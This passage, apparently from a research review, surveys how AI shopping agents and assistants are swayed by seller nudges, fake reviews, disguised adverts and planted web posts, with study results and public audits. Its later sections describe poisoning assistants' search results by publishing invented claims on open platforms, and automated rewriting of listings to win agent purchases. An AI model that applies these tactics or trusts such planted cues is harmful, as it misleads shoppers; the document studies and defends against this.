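The last column shows that a nudge has the largest effect on GPT-5 when the two products have equal ratings and prices. It then adds 53 points, compared with 13 when the ratings differ and GPT-5 mostly follows them. A seller who has already matched a competitor's price and rating could gain a great deal from one unverified sentence. Nobody tested people on these matched pairs, so they might rely on such a sentence too.

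A model can show a small response to nudges because it chooses products poorly. The nudges did not affect GPT-4.1 Nano's choices, but neither did ratings or prices, and it chose the first product it viewed in nearly every trial.

The effect of expert nudges depended strongly on the user's stated preferences. When agents were told in the prompt that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, the effect nearly disappeared. When they were told that the user highly valued them, agents followed the nudge almost every time and largely disregarded rating and price. A user who asks for "something experts recommend" may therefore make an agent much easier to mislead, because the agent in ABxLab had no evidence beyond the shop's own claim that any expert had recommended the product.

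### What a sentence is worth in money

When GPT-4o compared two equivalent pairs of headphones at the same price, it nearly always chose the pair with an extra sentence, whether the sentence was a neutral fact or a claim about 10,000 customers. Because both kinds of sentence brought the count close to its maximum, counting choices can't show which had the stronger effect.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) took two products with matching specifications, ratings and prices, and added a sentence to one of the listings. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the sentence's "price-equivalent".

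Suppose two headlamps cost £30, and one listing adds that the lamp is a best seller. If the agent still picks that lamp 70% of the time at £32.40 (8% more) and 40% of the time at £33.60 (12% more), a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at about 10.7%. The sentence is worth £3.20 to the seller. (These figures are invented.)

The researchers swapped the order of the products and the one that received the sentence, so that neither could explain the result. The audit covered 113,472 trials with seven language models. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. These are the price-equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price:

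| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 | 2.0 |
| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 | 15.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 | 1.5 |
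| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The seller could charge GPT-4o about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones by using the claim about 10,000 customers. This claim appears to have a much larger effect than the one about 1,000 customers, but it also adds "best-selling", so the number alone may not explain the difference.

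A high price-equivalent doesn't prove that the agent made an error. If 100,000 people really bought the headphones, that is some evidence that the headphones are good. Buecheler and colleagues make this point, and they stipulated that every sentence was true. On a real page, though, a shopper can't easily check such a claim.

The last row of the table shows a clearer failure. One listing stated that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the competing product's listing stated that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it, which means the same thing. GPT-4o would pay 22% more for the product with the first wording. Llama-3.3-70B was unaffected.

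Agents were somewhat sensitive to whether a claim was relevant. When the researchers put "Recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine, the phrase had an effect of only about 2% on GPT-4o, compared with about 22% for a sentence naming suitable experts. A dishonest seller can invent a relevant expert as easily as an irrelevant one, so this sensitivity offers little protection.

Comparing models by these figures is risky, because a price-equivalent depends on how strongly price affects the agent's choices as well as on how persuasive the sentence is. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing products with the most persuasive sentences even when they cost more than twice as much. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when their prices differed by 10%, so price seems to have had very little effect on its choices.

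Estimates also differ between studies. Allouah and colleagues calculated that the "Overall Pick" badge offset a 92% higher price with Claude Sonnet 4, far more than any sentence in the table did with Claude Sonnet. A platform's badge may be more credible than a seller's sentence. Another possible reason is that the products in *A Cue's Hidden Price* were equivalent, which makes a price difference stand out. ABxLab found the same pattern, with Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rising from 30 points to 93 once ratings were equal. The price difference that a persuasive phrase can offset probably depends on how different the products are, so no single figure applies to real shops.

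Within one setting, the ranking of sentences is more reliable than the percentages. Rewording the task changed the percentages for the strongest sentences by up to about 8 points, and each category had only six pairs of products.

Sellers can automate the search for effective wording. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI agent the sales figures from ACES and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new description made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in some of the others it had a large effect, adding 15.4 percentage points to a toilet paper's share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases and 21.8 to a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's. Such a description can be entirely accurate, so checking its facts would not remove the effect.

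### Fake popularity and fake credentials

Social proof, the suggestion that many other people have chosen something, is the most dependable of these techniques. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on lists of ten invented coffee machines or cameras. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite one product's description to include a persuasive technique and paraphrase the other nine so that the altered one would not stand out. They then asked six models for suggestions, 100 times for each setup.

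Claims that a product was popular raised the rate at which models recommended it by an average of about 10 to 22 percentage points. These averages include only the products with a statistically significant change, usually three to eight of the ten, so the effect on a typical product was smaller.

Scarcity claims lowered the recommendation rate by 13.5 to 22.6 points where their effect was significant, and exclusivity claims lowered it by 16 to 46 points. ACES also found that scarcity labels had either no clear effect or a negative one. GPT-4o was a partial exception. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, it preferred the product with few left in stock when prices were equal, but a price difference of 1.6% was enough to remove that preference. Claude Sonnet avoided such products even at equal prices.

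Appeals to authority had different effects across the studies. In *Bias Beware*, the direction of the effect depended on the model and product, while the Wirecutter sentence was the strongest nudge in ABxLab. Wording may explain the difference, since ABxLab named a publication known for testing products, and the coffee machine result shows how much the choice of expert matters.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested false claims in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Some of the businesses advertised invented credentials or popularity. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted both, but two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, paid more to the dishonest businesses. Resistance evidently varies a great deal between models, as it did with planted pages.

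*AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that rate for nine models over 6,156 shopping trips, with only Claude Opus never buying the deal. Such a rate depends heavily on how the deal looked and what else was for sale.

### Praise without facts

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, changed the text of reviews, whereas the experiments described above changed labels, totals and descriptions. They collected products and reviews from two Chinese shopping sites, JD and Taobao, for a benchmark called ARSBench.

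They first measured how much of the review text described or judged a concrete product attribute, such as battery life, and found that only about 20% did, by number of characters. Most of the rest contained no information about any attribute. Because ordinary reviews contain so little detail, a paid review that offers only vague praise looks much like an honest one.

The researchers then asked two models to rank products and selected the product that came last. They added one sentence of praise that mentioned no attribute to a growing share of its reviews. They left the original reviews intact and added no facts or instructions to the model. On average across 20 product categories, the product rose in the ranking, and it rose further as more of its reviews contained the praise.

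A product that starts in last place can only stay there or rise, so some improvement could come from random variation between rankings. But random variation can't easily explain why the product kept climbing as the researchers added more praise. More likely, the models treated the amount of praise as evidence of quality.

Repeating one forged authority made little difference in SearchGEO, which seems to contradict this finding, but those repeats were obvious copies. The praise in ARSBench appeared in reviews that seemed to come from separate customers, which is closer to SearchGEO's apparent consensus. The two benchmarks also measured different outcomes, and a product can rise from last place without the assistant ever recommending it.

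If this reading is right, a model that discounts duplicates still has no defence against a campaign that uses many accounts. The ten positive reviews that might come from a single campaign pose the same problem. Hou and colleagues' remedy, Sieve, keeps only claims about attributes and merges repeated ones.

### What mock shops leave out

The agents in ACES, ABxLab and *A Cue's Hidden Price* had to choose a product. They couldn't leave, search for an independent test or ask the user, as a careful shopper might after finding an implausible claim. An agent with more freedom may therefore buy doubtful products less often than the agents in these experiments did. But the agents that Ersoy and colleagues tested on dark patterns could explore whole sites and still made many mistakes, so more freedom doesn't by itself make an agent careful.

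The shops also contain little evidence that could contradict a seller's claims. ACES has no product pages, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* shows two short cards. An agent that sees only a title and a star rating can't check "lasts all night" against a specification table or reviews from disappointed buyers. These experiments therefore measure how much a cue affects an agent's choice when the agent has almost no evidence against it.

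Experiments in simulated shops also don't usually show how much the user loses. The researchers in the British experiment could estimate the loss from Which?'s test scores, but in most mock shops nobody knows which product is best. The price-equivalent comes closest to measuring harm, because paying 13% more for an equivalent pair of headphones is a definite loss.

Finally, the researchers usually changed one product at a time. A claim of 100,000 customers makes a product stand out when only one seller makes it, but if all eight do, agents can't use it to choose between them and may fall back on price or position. Allouah and colleagues note that the gains they measured could grow or shrink if several sellers rewrote their listings at once. In a real market sellers would copy whatever worked, so a cue's lasting advantage may be smaller than its effect in a mock shop.

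## Whether people and models can recognise fake reviews and disguised adverts

On a real product page, unlike in most mock shops, a web assistant often gets the text of the reviews. If the wording showed which reviews were fake, the assistant could ignore them.

### Fifty reviews, half of them by ChatGPT

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people and models can recognise fake reviews, using 50 reviews of home and kitchen products. They took 25 at random from a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews and had ChatGPT o1 write the other 25 from product listings. To make the fakes convincing, they measured how Amazon customers write, then told the model to vary the length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

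The researchers matched the two groups as a whole rather than pairing individual reviews. Statistical tests showed no significant differences in features such as length, star rating and number of mistakes, but with only 25 reviews in each group, the tests could miss quite large differences. For example, the machine-written reviews averaged 66 words, compared with 36 for the real ones.

A sample of 288 UK adults judged all 50 reviews and were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Their confidence averaged 67%, and the more confident people were no more accurate. Seven language models judged the same reviews three times each, and none scored above 50%. The table shows the people and five of the models:

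| | Real reviews recognised | Fake reviews recognised |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT o1 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 30.7% |

Most of the models classified nearly every review as real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the fake reviews, recognised one only once in 75 attempts. Always answering "real" can make sense if most reviews are real, and in this test it scored as well as any other strategy the models used.

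People and models also relied on different cues. People distrusted high ratings, which helped them catch five-star fakes but also made them reject real five-star reviews. Models were more likely to classify long reviews as real, so they did better on long real reviews and worse on long fakes. A seller could therefore get more fake reviews past a model by asking for longer ones.

The models date from early 2025, and none was trained for the task. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to detect machine-written reviews did well at a task people found difficult. They also cite studies suggesting that such detectors can fail on text written by an unfamiliar model.

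A more basic limit is that the experiment tested who wrote a review, not whether it was honest. Shoppers mostly need to know whether a seller paid for a review, and that may be true of some of the 25 Amazon reviews. A genuine buyer may also use a chatbot to write up a sincere opinion.

### Shoppers looking for bought reviews

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether shoppers can tell which products have bought reviews. They knew the answers for about 1,500 Amazon products, because research assistants had watched the private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. In July 2023, 401 people each looked at ten product pages and estimated the probability that the seller had bought reviews. The average estimate was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for the others.

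Those pages showed ratings but not the text of the reviews. In a second survey, 100 other people could open a sample of ten reviews for each product, and they did so 86% of the time. After reading the reviews, they gave average estimates of 35.2% for products with bought reviews and 34.8% for honest ones, so reading had not helped them distinguish the two.

The payment rule makes the exact percentages doubtful. An answer of 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had bought reviews and 60 cents if not, so anyone who thought the seller probably hadn't bought reviews would have earned most, on average, by answering 0%. But this can't explain why people gave almost the same answers for products with bought reviews as for those without.

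The researchers also removed a possible clue from the main survey by replacing each product's rating and number of reviews with random values. In the real data, the median number of reviews was 77 for products with bought reviews and 274 for their close competitors. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* calls a high number of reviews one of the best signs of a credible rating. A low number is less informative, since the median for all products in the searches was only 51.

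The participants took little notice of the number of reviews. They became more suspicious as the rating rose, although the two kinds of product had almost identical average ratings (4.34 and 4.31 stars).

### Signals outside the text

People who sell reviews work hard to make them look real. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, a co-author of the Amazon study, says they have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter. Typically, the reviewer buys the product at full price, posts five stars and then gets the money back through PayPal, so the review's "verified purchase" mark is accurate. Meng and colleagues recommend purchase verification as a defence against machine-written reviews. Verification would make it expensive to post thousands of those, but it wouldn't stop reviews from buyers who are secretly refunded.

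Sellers find it harder to hide that they recruit from the same small pool of reviewers. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, linked any two Amazon products that had a reviewer in common. Products with bought reviews formed tight clusters because they shared many reviewers. Products without bought reviews draw on millions of customers, so they seldom have many reviewers in common.

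The researchers trained detectors on 80% of their products, including the known buyers of reviews, and tested them on the rest:

| Information used | Products classified correctly | Review buyers caught | Honest products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, dates and other metadata | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Words in the reviews | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
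| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All of these | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Calling every product honest would have scored about 57%, so the words did contain some information. This is consistent with the results with shoppers, because the detector pooled all of a product's reviews and had learned from hundreds of known cases, while a shopper reads a few reviews and rarely finds out which were fake. Sellers can also change wording more easily than they can find new reviewers.

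A shop also has evidence that it doesn't publish. *JARVIS* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at JD.com, a large Chinese online shop. For each suspicious review, the system finds the 25 most similar reviews from the past 30 days. It then looks up the accounts, devices and internet addresses behind them, along with other reviews from the same sources. A language model uses all this to decide whether the suspicious review is deceptive.

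On a test set drawn from 300,000 reviews, 98.8% of the reviews that the system flagged were deceptive, and it caught 90.1% of the deceptive ones. Removing the accounts, devices and addresses hurt performance more than removing the similar reviews. The system used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight language model with no special training for this task. It probably did so much better than the models in Meng and colleagues' test because it had better evidence, but the tests aren't directly comparable, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which reviews were deceptive.

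Timing can also expose a fake-review campaign even when each review looks genuine. *TH-GNN* (2026) tested detectors against simulated attacks in which AI agents wrote fluent reviews and built up plausible rating histories. Its own detector, which combines timing with links between accounts, had a detection rate of 82.5% to 84.3% on these attacks. Detectors that relied only on text or on statistical oddities did much worse.

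Even a shop can miss a careful campaign of fake reviews. In *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report accuracy of up to 89.8% on data from Amazon and 88.3% on data from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform. But they note that fake reviewers coordinate in private groups that the shop can't see, and may post at different times to avoid a suspicious burst of reviews. New products are especially difficult because they have few reviews, and therefore few links to analyse.

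A web assistant that has only the product page is in a much weaker position than the shop:

| Signal | What the shop sees | What the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and dates | All reviews | Reviews on the retrieved page |
| "Verified purchase" mark | The purchase itself | The mark, if extraction keeps it |
| A reviewer's other reviews | All of them | Only those on public profiles, if it opens them |
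| Products with the same reviewers | All of them | Only what it can piece together from many public pages |
| Accounts that share a device or internet address | Yes | No |
| Refunds paid outside the shop | No | No |

He and colleagues built their network from public Amazon pages, so an outsider can use some of these signals. But they had to collect reviews for thousands of products, far more than an assistant would fetch to answer one question about a headlamp. A shop or a specialist service could do the analysis in advance and give assistants the results.

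### Adverts that look like articles

A disguised advert should be easier to recognise than a bought review, because many countries require advertisers to label it. *Paid to Look Like Truth* examined how advertorials meet this requirement with inconspicuous labels.

The researchers compiled a list of 450 news sites and visited it five times from each of three locations, two in the EU and one in the US, between October 2024 and February 2025. They then followed the adverts to the pages they linked to. Their detector counted a page as a "problematic advertorial" only if it passed two tests:

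- The page contained typical parts of an advertorial, such as a block of testimonials, or one of 103 disclaimer phrases in seven languages.
- The domain looked suspicious to a classifier trained mainly on data from 19 security, safety and analytics services.

On 731 pages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the detector caught about 60% of the advertorials and wrongly flagged no ordinary adverts. The lack of false alarms is less impressive than it seems, because reviewers in an earlier round of labelling had relied mainly on disclaimers and page layout, which the detector's page test also checks. Both the reviewers and the detector could therefore miss an advertorial that lacks these signs.

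Depending on the location they were viewed from, between 34.7% and 36.6% of the news sites, including The Guardian, EuroNews and CNN, showed at least one advert that led to a problematic advertorial. The study left out paid articles that news outlets publish themselves, so these figures don't measure the share of news articles that are adverts. They also don't show how often web assistants read advertorials, because people reached these pages by clicking adverts, whereas an assistant usually finds pages through search. The risk could be greatest for health questions, because 44.5% of the advertorials promoted health products or services.

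Many of the pages disclosed that they were adverts. A short banner such as "Advertorial" typically appeared at the top, while the full disclaimer was about 96% of the way down the page. In 42% of cases, the contrast between the disclaimer and its background was below the accepted minimum for readable text. The type in 69% of disclaimers and banners was smaller than the page's median.

Pale colours and small type make a disclaimer harder for people to notice, and perhaps also for an agent that reads screenshots. They make no difference to an assistant that reads plain text, so if extraction keeps the whole page, the assistant may be more likely than a person to notice the disclaimer. It still has to connect a disclaimer at the bottom of the page with the claims above it, and some advertorials have no clear disclaimer at all.

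By comparing pages, the researchers found the same comment thread, with the same users in the same order, on several weight-loss sites, and one invented author on at least 11 domains. Of the domains with registration records, 56% were less than two years old. These signs are not obvious from a single page, but the information is public, unlike a shop's device records, so an assistant could search for a testimonial's exact words or look up a domain's age.

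### Detecting promotional language

When an advert has no label, a detector has to rely on the advert's wording. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) studied adverts that language models had written into AI assistants' answers, not adverts on web pages. Their experiment is still useful because they tested what happens when advertisers change their style to avoid detection.

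They trained seven detectors on AI answers with and without adverts. They then had language models write new adverts for the same products in four styles, either open or covert and either emotional or factual. For most detectors, covert factual adverts from newer models were the hardest to catch:

| Detector | Adverts like those in training | Covert factual adverts by newer models |
|---|---|---|
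| ModernBERT, labelling individual words or parts of words | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using word lists | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector shows that a trained model can recognise subtle promotion. The simpler detectors, which would run more easily on a phone or laptop, seem to have depended on enthusiastic wording, which an advert such as "Quarry Pro, battery life 30 hours" does not contain.

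These results may not apply to shop pages. The detectors looked for a promotional passage in an otherwise neutral answer, but on a product page the seller's own description is promotional too. An honest buyer who loves a headlamp may also write much like an advertiser, so recognising promotional language doesn't show whether anybody paid for it.

### What a warning from a detector is worth

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the reviews it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 10% of reviews are fake, then out of 1,000 reviews:

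```
fake reviews flagged:     100 × 0.9 = 90
honest reviews flagged:   900 × 0.1 = 90
```

Suppose one in ten of a shop's reviews is fake, and half of the reviews a detector flags are honest. If half of all reviews were fake, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment, 90% of the reviews the same detector flagged would be fake. A detector can therefore look much more reliable in a balanced test than it would be in a real shop.

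The people in that experiment caught 36% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 34% of the real reviews. If 10% of reviews were fake, only about 10% of the reviews they flagged would be fake, no better than choosing at random. The best detector from He and colleagues would do better. If sellers had bought reviews for 19% of products, the share Gandhi and colleagues observed in their data, it would be right for 62% of the products it flagged.

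Whether that is good enough depends on what the assistant does with the warning. Accusing a seller of fraud on a 50% or 62% chance would be unfair. Leaving flagged reviews out of a summary is easier to justify. In the example of 1,000 reviews, 820 would remain, of which only 10 are fake. But this helps only if the honest reviews that the detector discards are similar to the ones it keeps. If the detector is more likely to flag praise as fake, as people are, the honest reviews it discards would be mostly favourable, and good products would look worse.

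An assistant that has only the text can find disclaimers, copied passages and some promotional language, but it can't see whether a reviewer received a refund. When a paid reviewer really bought the product, as with the Fennel 2, the assistant has to judge the reviewer's claim against the other evidence on the page, which it can do without knowing who was paid.

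## Audits and reported cases from assistants in public use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave models pages or shops they had prepared. Researchers audit an assistant in public use by asking it a fixed set of questions and measuring its answers, which can show how common a problem is among those questions. Reported cases are attempts to trace a single wrong answer to its source, and they can show how the error happened.

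### The same question by five routes

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, audited product recommendations using 117 questions that people had typed to chatbots. They sent each question three times by each of five routes: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the same two services' APIs (which let software send questions without using the website), and Google search. They sent the requests from the Netherlands in September 2026, without logging in. Of 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced an answer. Nearly all the rest were Google searches, because the researchers could recover an AI Overview from only 134 of 351.

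Even the same assistant often recommended different products when asked the same question again. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of products that two answers shared by the total number of distinct products across the two answers. When they repeated a question, the overlap averaged 18% on the ChatGPT website, 29% on Gemini's and 42% in AI Overviews. The true figures are higher, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. In Fractl's test with invented companies, about half of the suggested brands changed when the agency asked the same question twice, according to ConsumerAffairs.

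The assistants also differed in how firmly they recommended products. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference ("my pick would be...") in 79% of the answers that recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT is therefore more likely to present a claim from a seller's page as personal advice. The firm tone is also misleading because ChatGPT may well pick a different product if asked again.

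The sources overlapped even less than the products. The ChatGPT and Gemini websites each typically displayed three sites, and the overlap for the same question averaged 5.4%. In 76.7% of comparisons, they had no site in common. Two lists of three that share one site have an overlap of 20%, so the average is about one shared site in every four comparisons. A user who checks ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's will usually see different sources, but those sources may not be independent, even if the answers agree.

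The audit also sent the same question to each assistant's website and API within a fraction of a second. ChatGPT's website and API shared an average of 12.0% of the sites they displayed, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. Part of this gap is ordinary variation, since two requests to the same website shared only 26.0% of sites for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. But the kinds of site also differed. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its website to display YouTube and 29 points more likely to display Reddit. ChatGPT's API displayed manufacturers' sites more often than its website did, and technology publications less often.

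The cause is unclear. The researchers matched the API models to the websites as closely as they could, but the ChatGPT website did not show which model was answering. A test run through an API therefore doesn't show what consumers see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that most earlier research on models as shopping advisers, in which they include ACES and *Bias Beware*, relied on APIs and researcher-written questions. Such experiments can still show that a badge or a popularity claim changes a model's choice, but their percentages may not apply to the product that people use.

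In the ChatGPT API, search returned an average of 37 pages per question, but the answer cited about three. A manipulated page among the others might have influenced the recommendation without appearing in the list of sources, and nobody outside the company, including auditors, can tell whether this happened.

### Disagreement is not an error rate

In another audit, from September 2026, Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, put 220 shopping questions to free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (The News International, 2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced "a repeatable factual conflict", for example over a price or a specification. *Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time* (Cawley, 2026) presents this figure as an error rate, although it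 counts questions that produced conflicts, not wrong answers.

The share of questions on which assistants conflict is very different from the share of answers that are wrong. If three assistants give a laptop's correct weight and a fourth consistently gives another, the question counts as a conflict although only a quarter of the answers are wrong. If every conflict were like this, about 22% of all answers would be wrong. The real figure could be higher, since assistants can also agree on a mistake, which a count of conflicts would miss. Product.ai also sells a remedy for the problem it measured.

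### Do AI Overviews match their sources?

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared answers with the pages they cited. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 separate factual claims and checked each claim against the text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims:

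- No cited page mentioned the claim (7.0%).
- A cited page contradicted it (2.7%).
- The cited pages disagreed with one another (1.4%).

One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The true rate is probably lower than 11%, partly because the researchers did not retrieve cited pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed between the search and the check, which made accurate forecasts look wrong.

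These figures measure whether an Overview is faithful to its sources. They don't directly measure whether it is true, and an Overview that accurately repeats a bought review or a planted page counts as fully supported. The 11% is therefore an estimate of the errors added in writing the Overview, and it excludes errors already in the sources. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources was largely unrelated to its faithfulness to them, so choosing better pages would not by itself stop a model from misreporting them.

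The study also included only 158 shopping searches, which produced 23 Overviews. Of the citations in those Overviews, 26% led to social media and other sites with user-generated content, compared with 54% of the ordinary results on the same first pages. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a similar share, 22%, among the sites that Overviews displayed for product questions. So Overviews rely less on content that anyone can post than the ordinary results do, but such content still makes up about a quarter of their sources.

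At least half of the pages that Overviews cited carried display adverts. This matters a great deal for publishers' income, which was the researchers' concern. It is weaker evidence of a risk to accuracy, because text extraction often drops adverts placed by ad networks.

### How many sources earn money from the recommendation

GetCited, a Berlin agency, counted how often assistants cite pages whose publishers profit from what they recommend. Clients pay the agency to get them into comparison articles that assistants are likely to use, so it benefits if companies believe that such articles determine what assistants say.

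*86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency GetCited and its partners put 3,334 questions in English, such as "which payroll software should I choose?", to ChatGPT, Google AI Overviews and Perplexity. They loaded the cited pages in a browser and searched each one for 22 signs of commercial content. Of 106,758 citations, 25.4% led to a page that disclosed a commercial interest.

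| Assistant | Citations leading to a disclosed commercial page | Answers with at least one | Answers based mostly on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

Most of these pages were affiliate articles, which accounted for 21.4% of citations. Advertising labels appeared on 1.8%, an overestimate because the search also matched phrases such as "employer-sponsored plans". Counting each cited page only once lowers the overall share from 25.4% to 20.5%. However, the scan would miss any paid article that lacked a disclosure in recognisable words.

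A review that earns an affiliate commission can still be accurate, and some of the most frequently cited affiliate publishers, such as TechRadar, test products themselves. The figures measure how often a publisher had a motive to recommend something, but not how often that motive changed the recommendation.

ChatGPT had the lowest share of commercial citations but the highest share of answers with at least one commercial citation, because it averaged 19 sources per answer. That average is hard to reconcile with the audit from the Netherlands, where the ChatGPT website displayed about three pages per answer. The two studies differed in their questions, dates, countries and methods of collecting sources. GetCited's figure of 91% of ChatGPT answers would probably have been much lower with three sources per answer, so it depends as much on how citations were recorded as on ChatGPT itself.

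### Links to risky shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested whether assistants send shoppers to the wrong shop. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, including Lululemon and Le Creuset, and whether the brands had regional websites. Podqi published the results in November. The fullest account is in Antipov (2026), *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*.

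Risky addresses appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The overall rate was about 9% of 6,795 answers, but it fell within one month from 12% in the first round of questions to 7% in the second. Quoting only the first round would overstate the overall rate by about a third.

"Risky" is also a broad category that covers shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could later buy. Podqi counted an answer as risky if it mentioned any such site, even in a warning. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that 57% of the risky answers recommended the site, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Assistants therefore recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its risky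 answers.

Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky addresses 16% of the time. The assistants occasionally invented a regional site for a brand that had none, so some of these errors did not come from any page. In another answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. The rate of risky links was about half as high for well-known brands as for smaller ones. FORGE found a similar pattern with planted names.

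Google and OpenAI responded that they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its high scores in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

The security company Netcraft reported a much lower rate from a narrower test. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retail brands, and 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained malicious links (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). This doesn't contradict Podqi's result, because Netcraft asked about large companies and counted links to phishing sites and malware, not to shops that were merely doubtful. Both firms sell protection against the threats they counted.

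### Invented facts in public answers

Some people have tested public assistants by planting a false fact on the real web. In the best-known case, a BBC journalist wrote a blog post claiming that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. According to Futurism, ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users. Nobody else had written about his hot-dog eating, so a search was unlikely to return anything that contradicted him. The case shows that one post can be enough to mislead an assistant when no other page discusses the subject.

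For a test, Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, invented a brand with an official FAQ page, then published a fake investigation of it on Medium, a site where anyone can post. According to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated the Medium article's false account of who founded the brand and where it was based, even though the official page contradicted it. Trusting an outside investigation over a company's own statements is often sensible, but the assistants mistook the article for a real investigation because it looked like one.

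Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested planted content much more systematically. They asked 120 questions of each of ten assistants, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and Chinese services such as Doubao and DeepSeek, and recorded which sites each one cited. Six to ten of each assistant's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 such platforms, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to doing both.

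In April 2026, they published 27 articles on nine of the sites that assistants preferred. The articles covered three topics:

- the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented engineering method that supposedly reduced a fault in fuel tanks by 94.7%
- the real debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers, with invented statistics
- an invented ergonomic keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%

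Each article contained invented names and numbers that the researchers could later look for in answers.

| Topic | Assistants that cited the articles within seven days | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

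The last two columns cover only assistants that cited the articles at least once, starting from the first day they did so. Of all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

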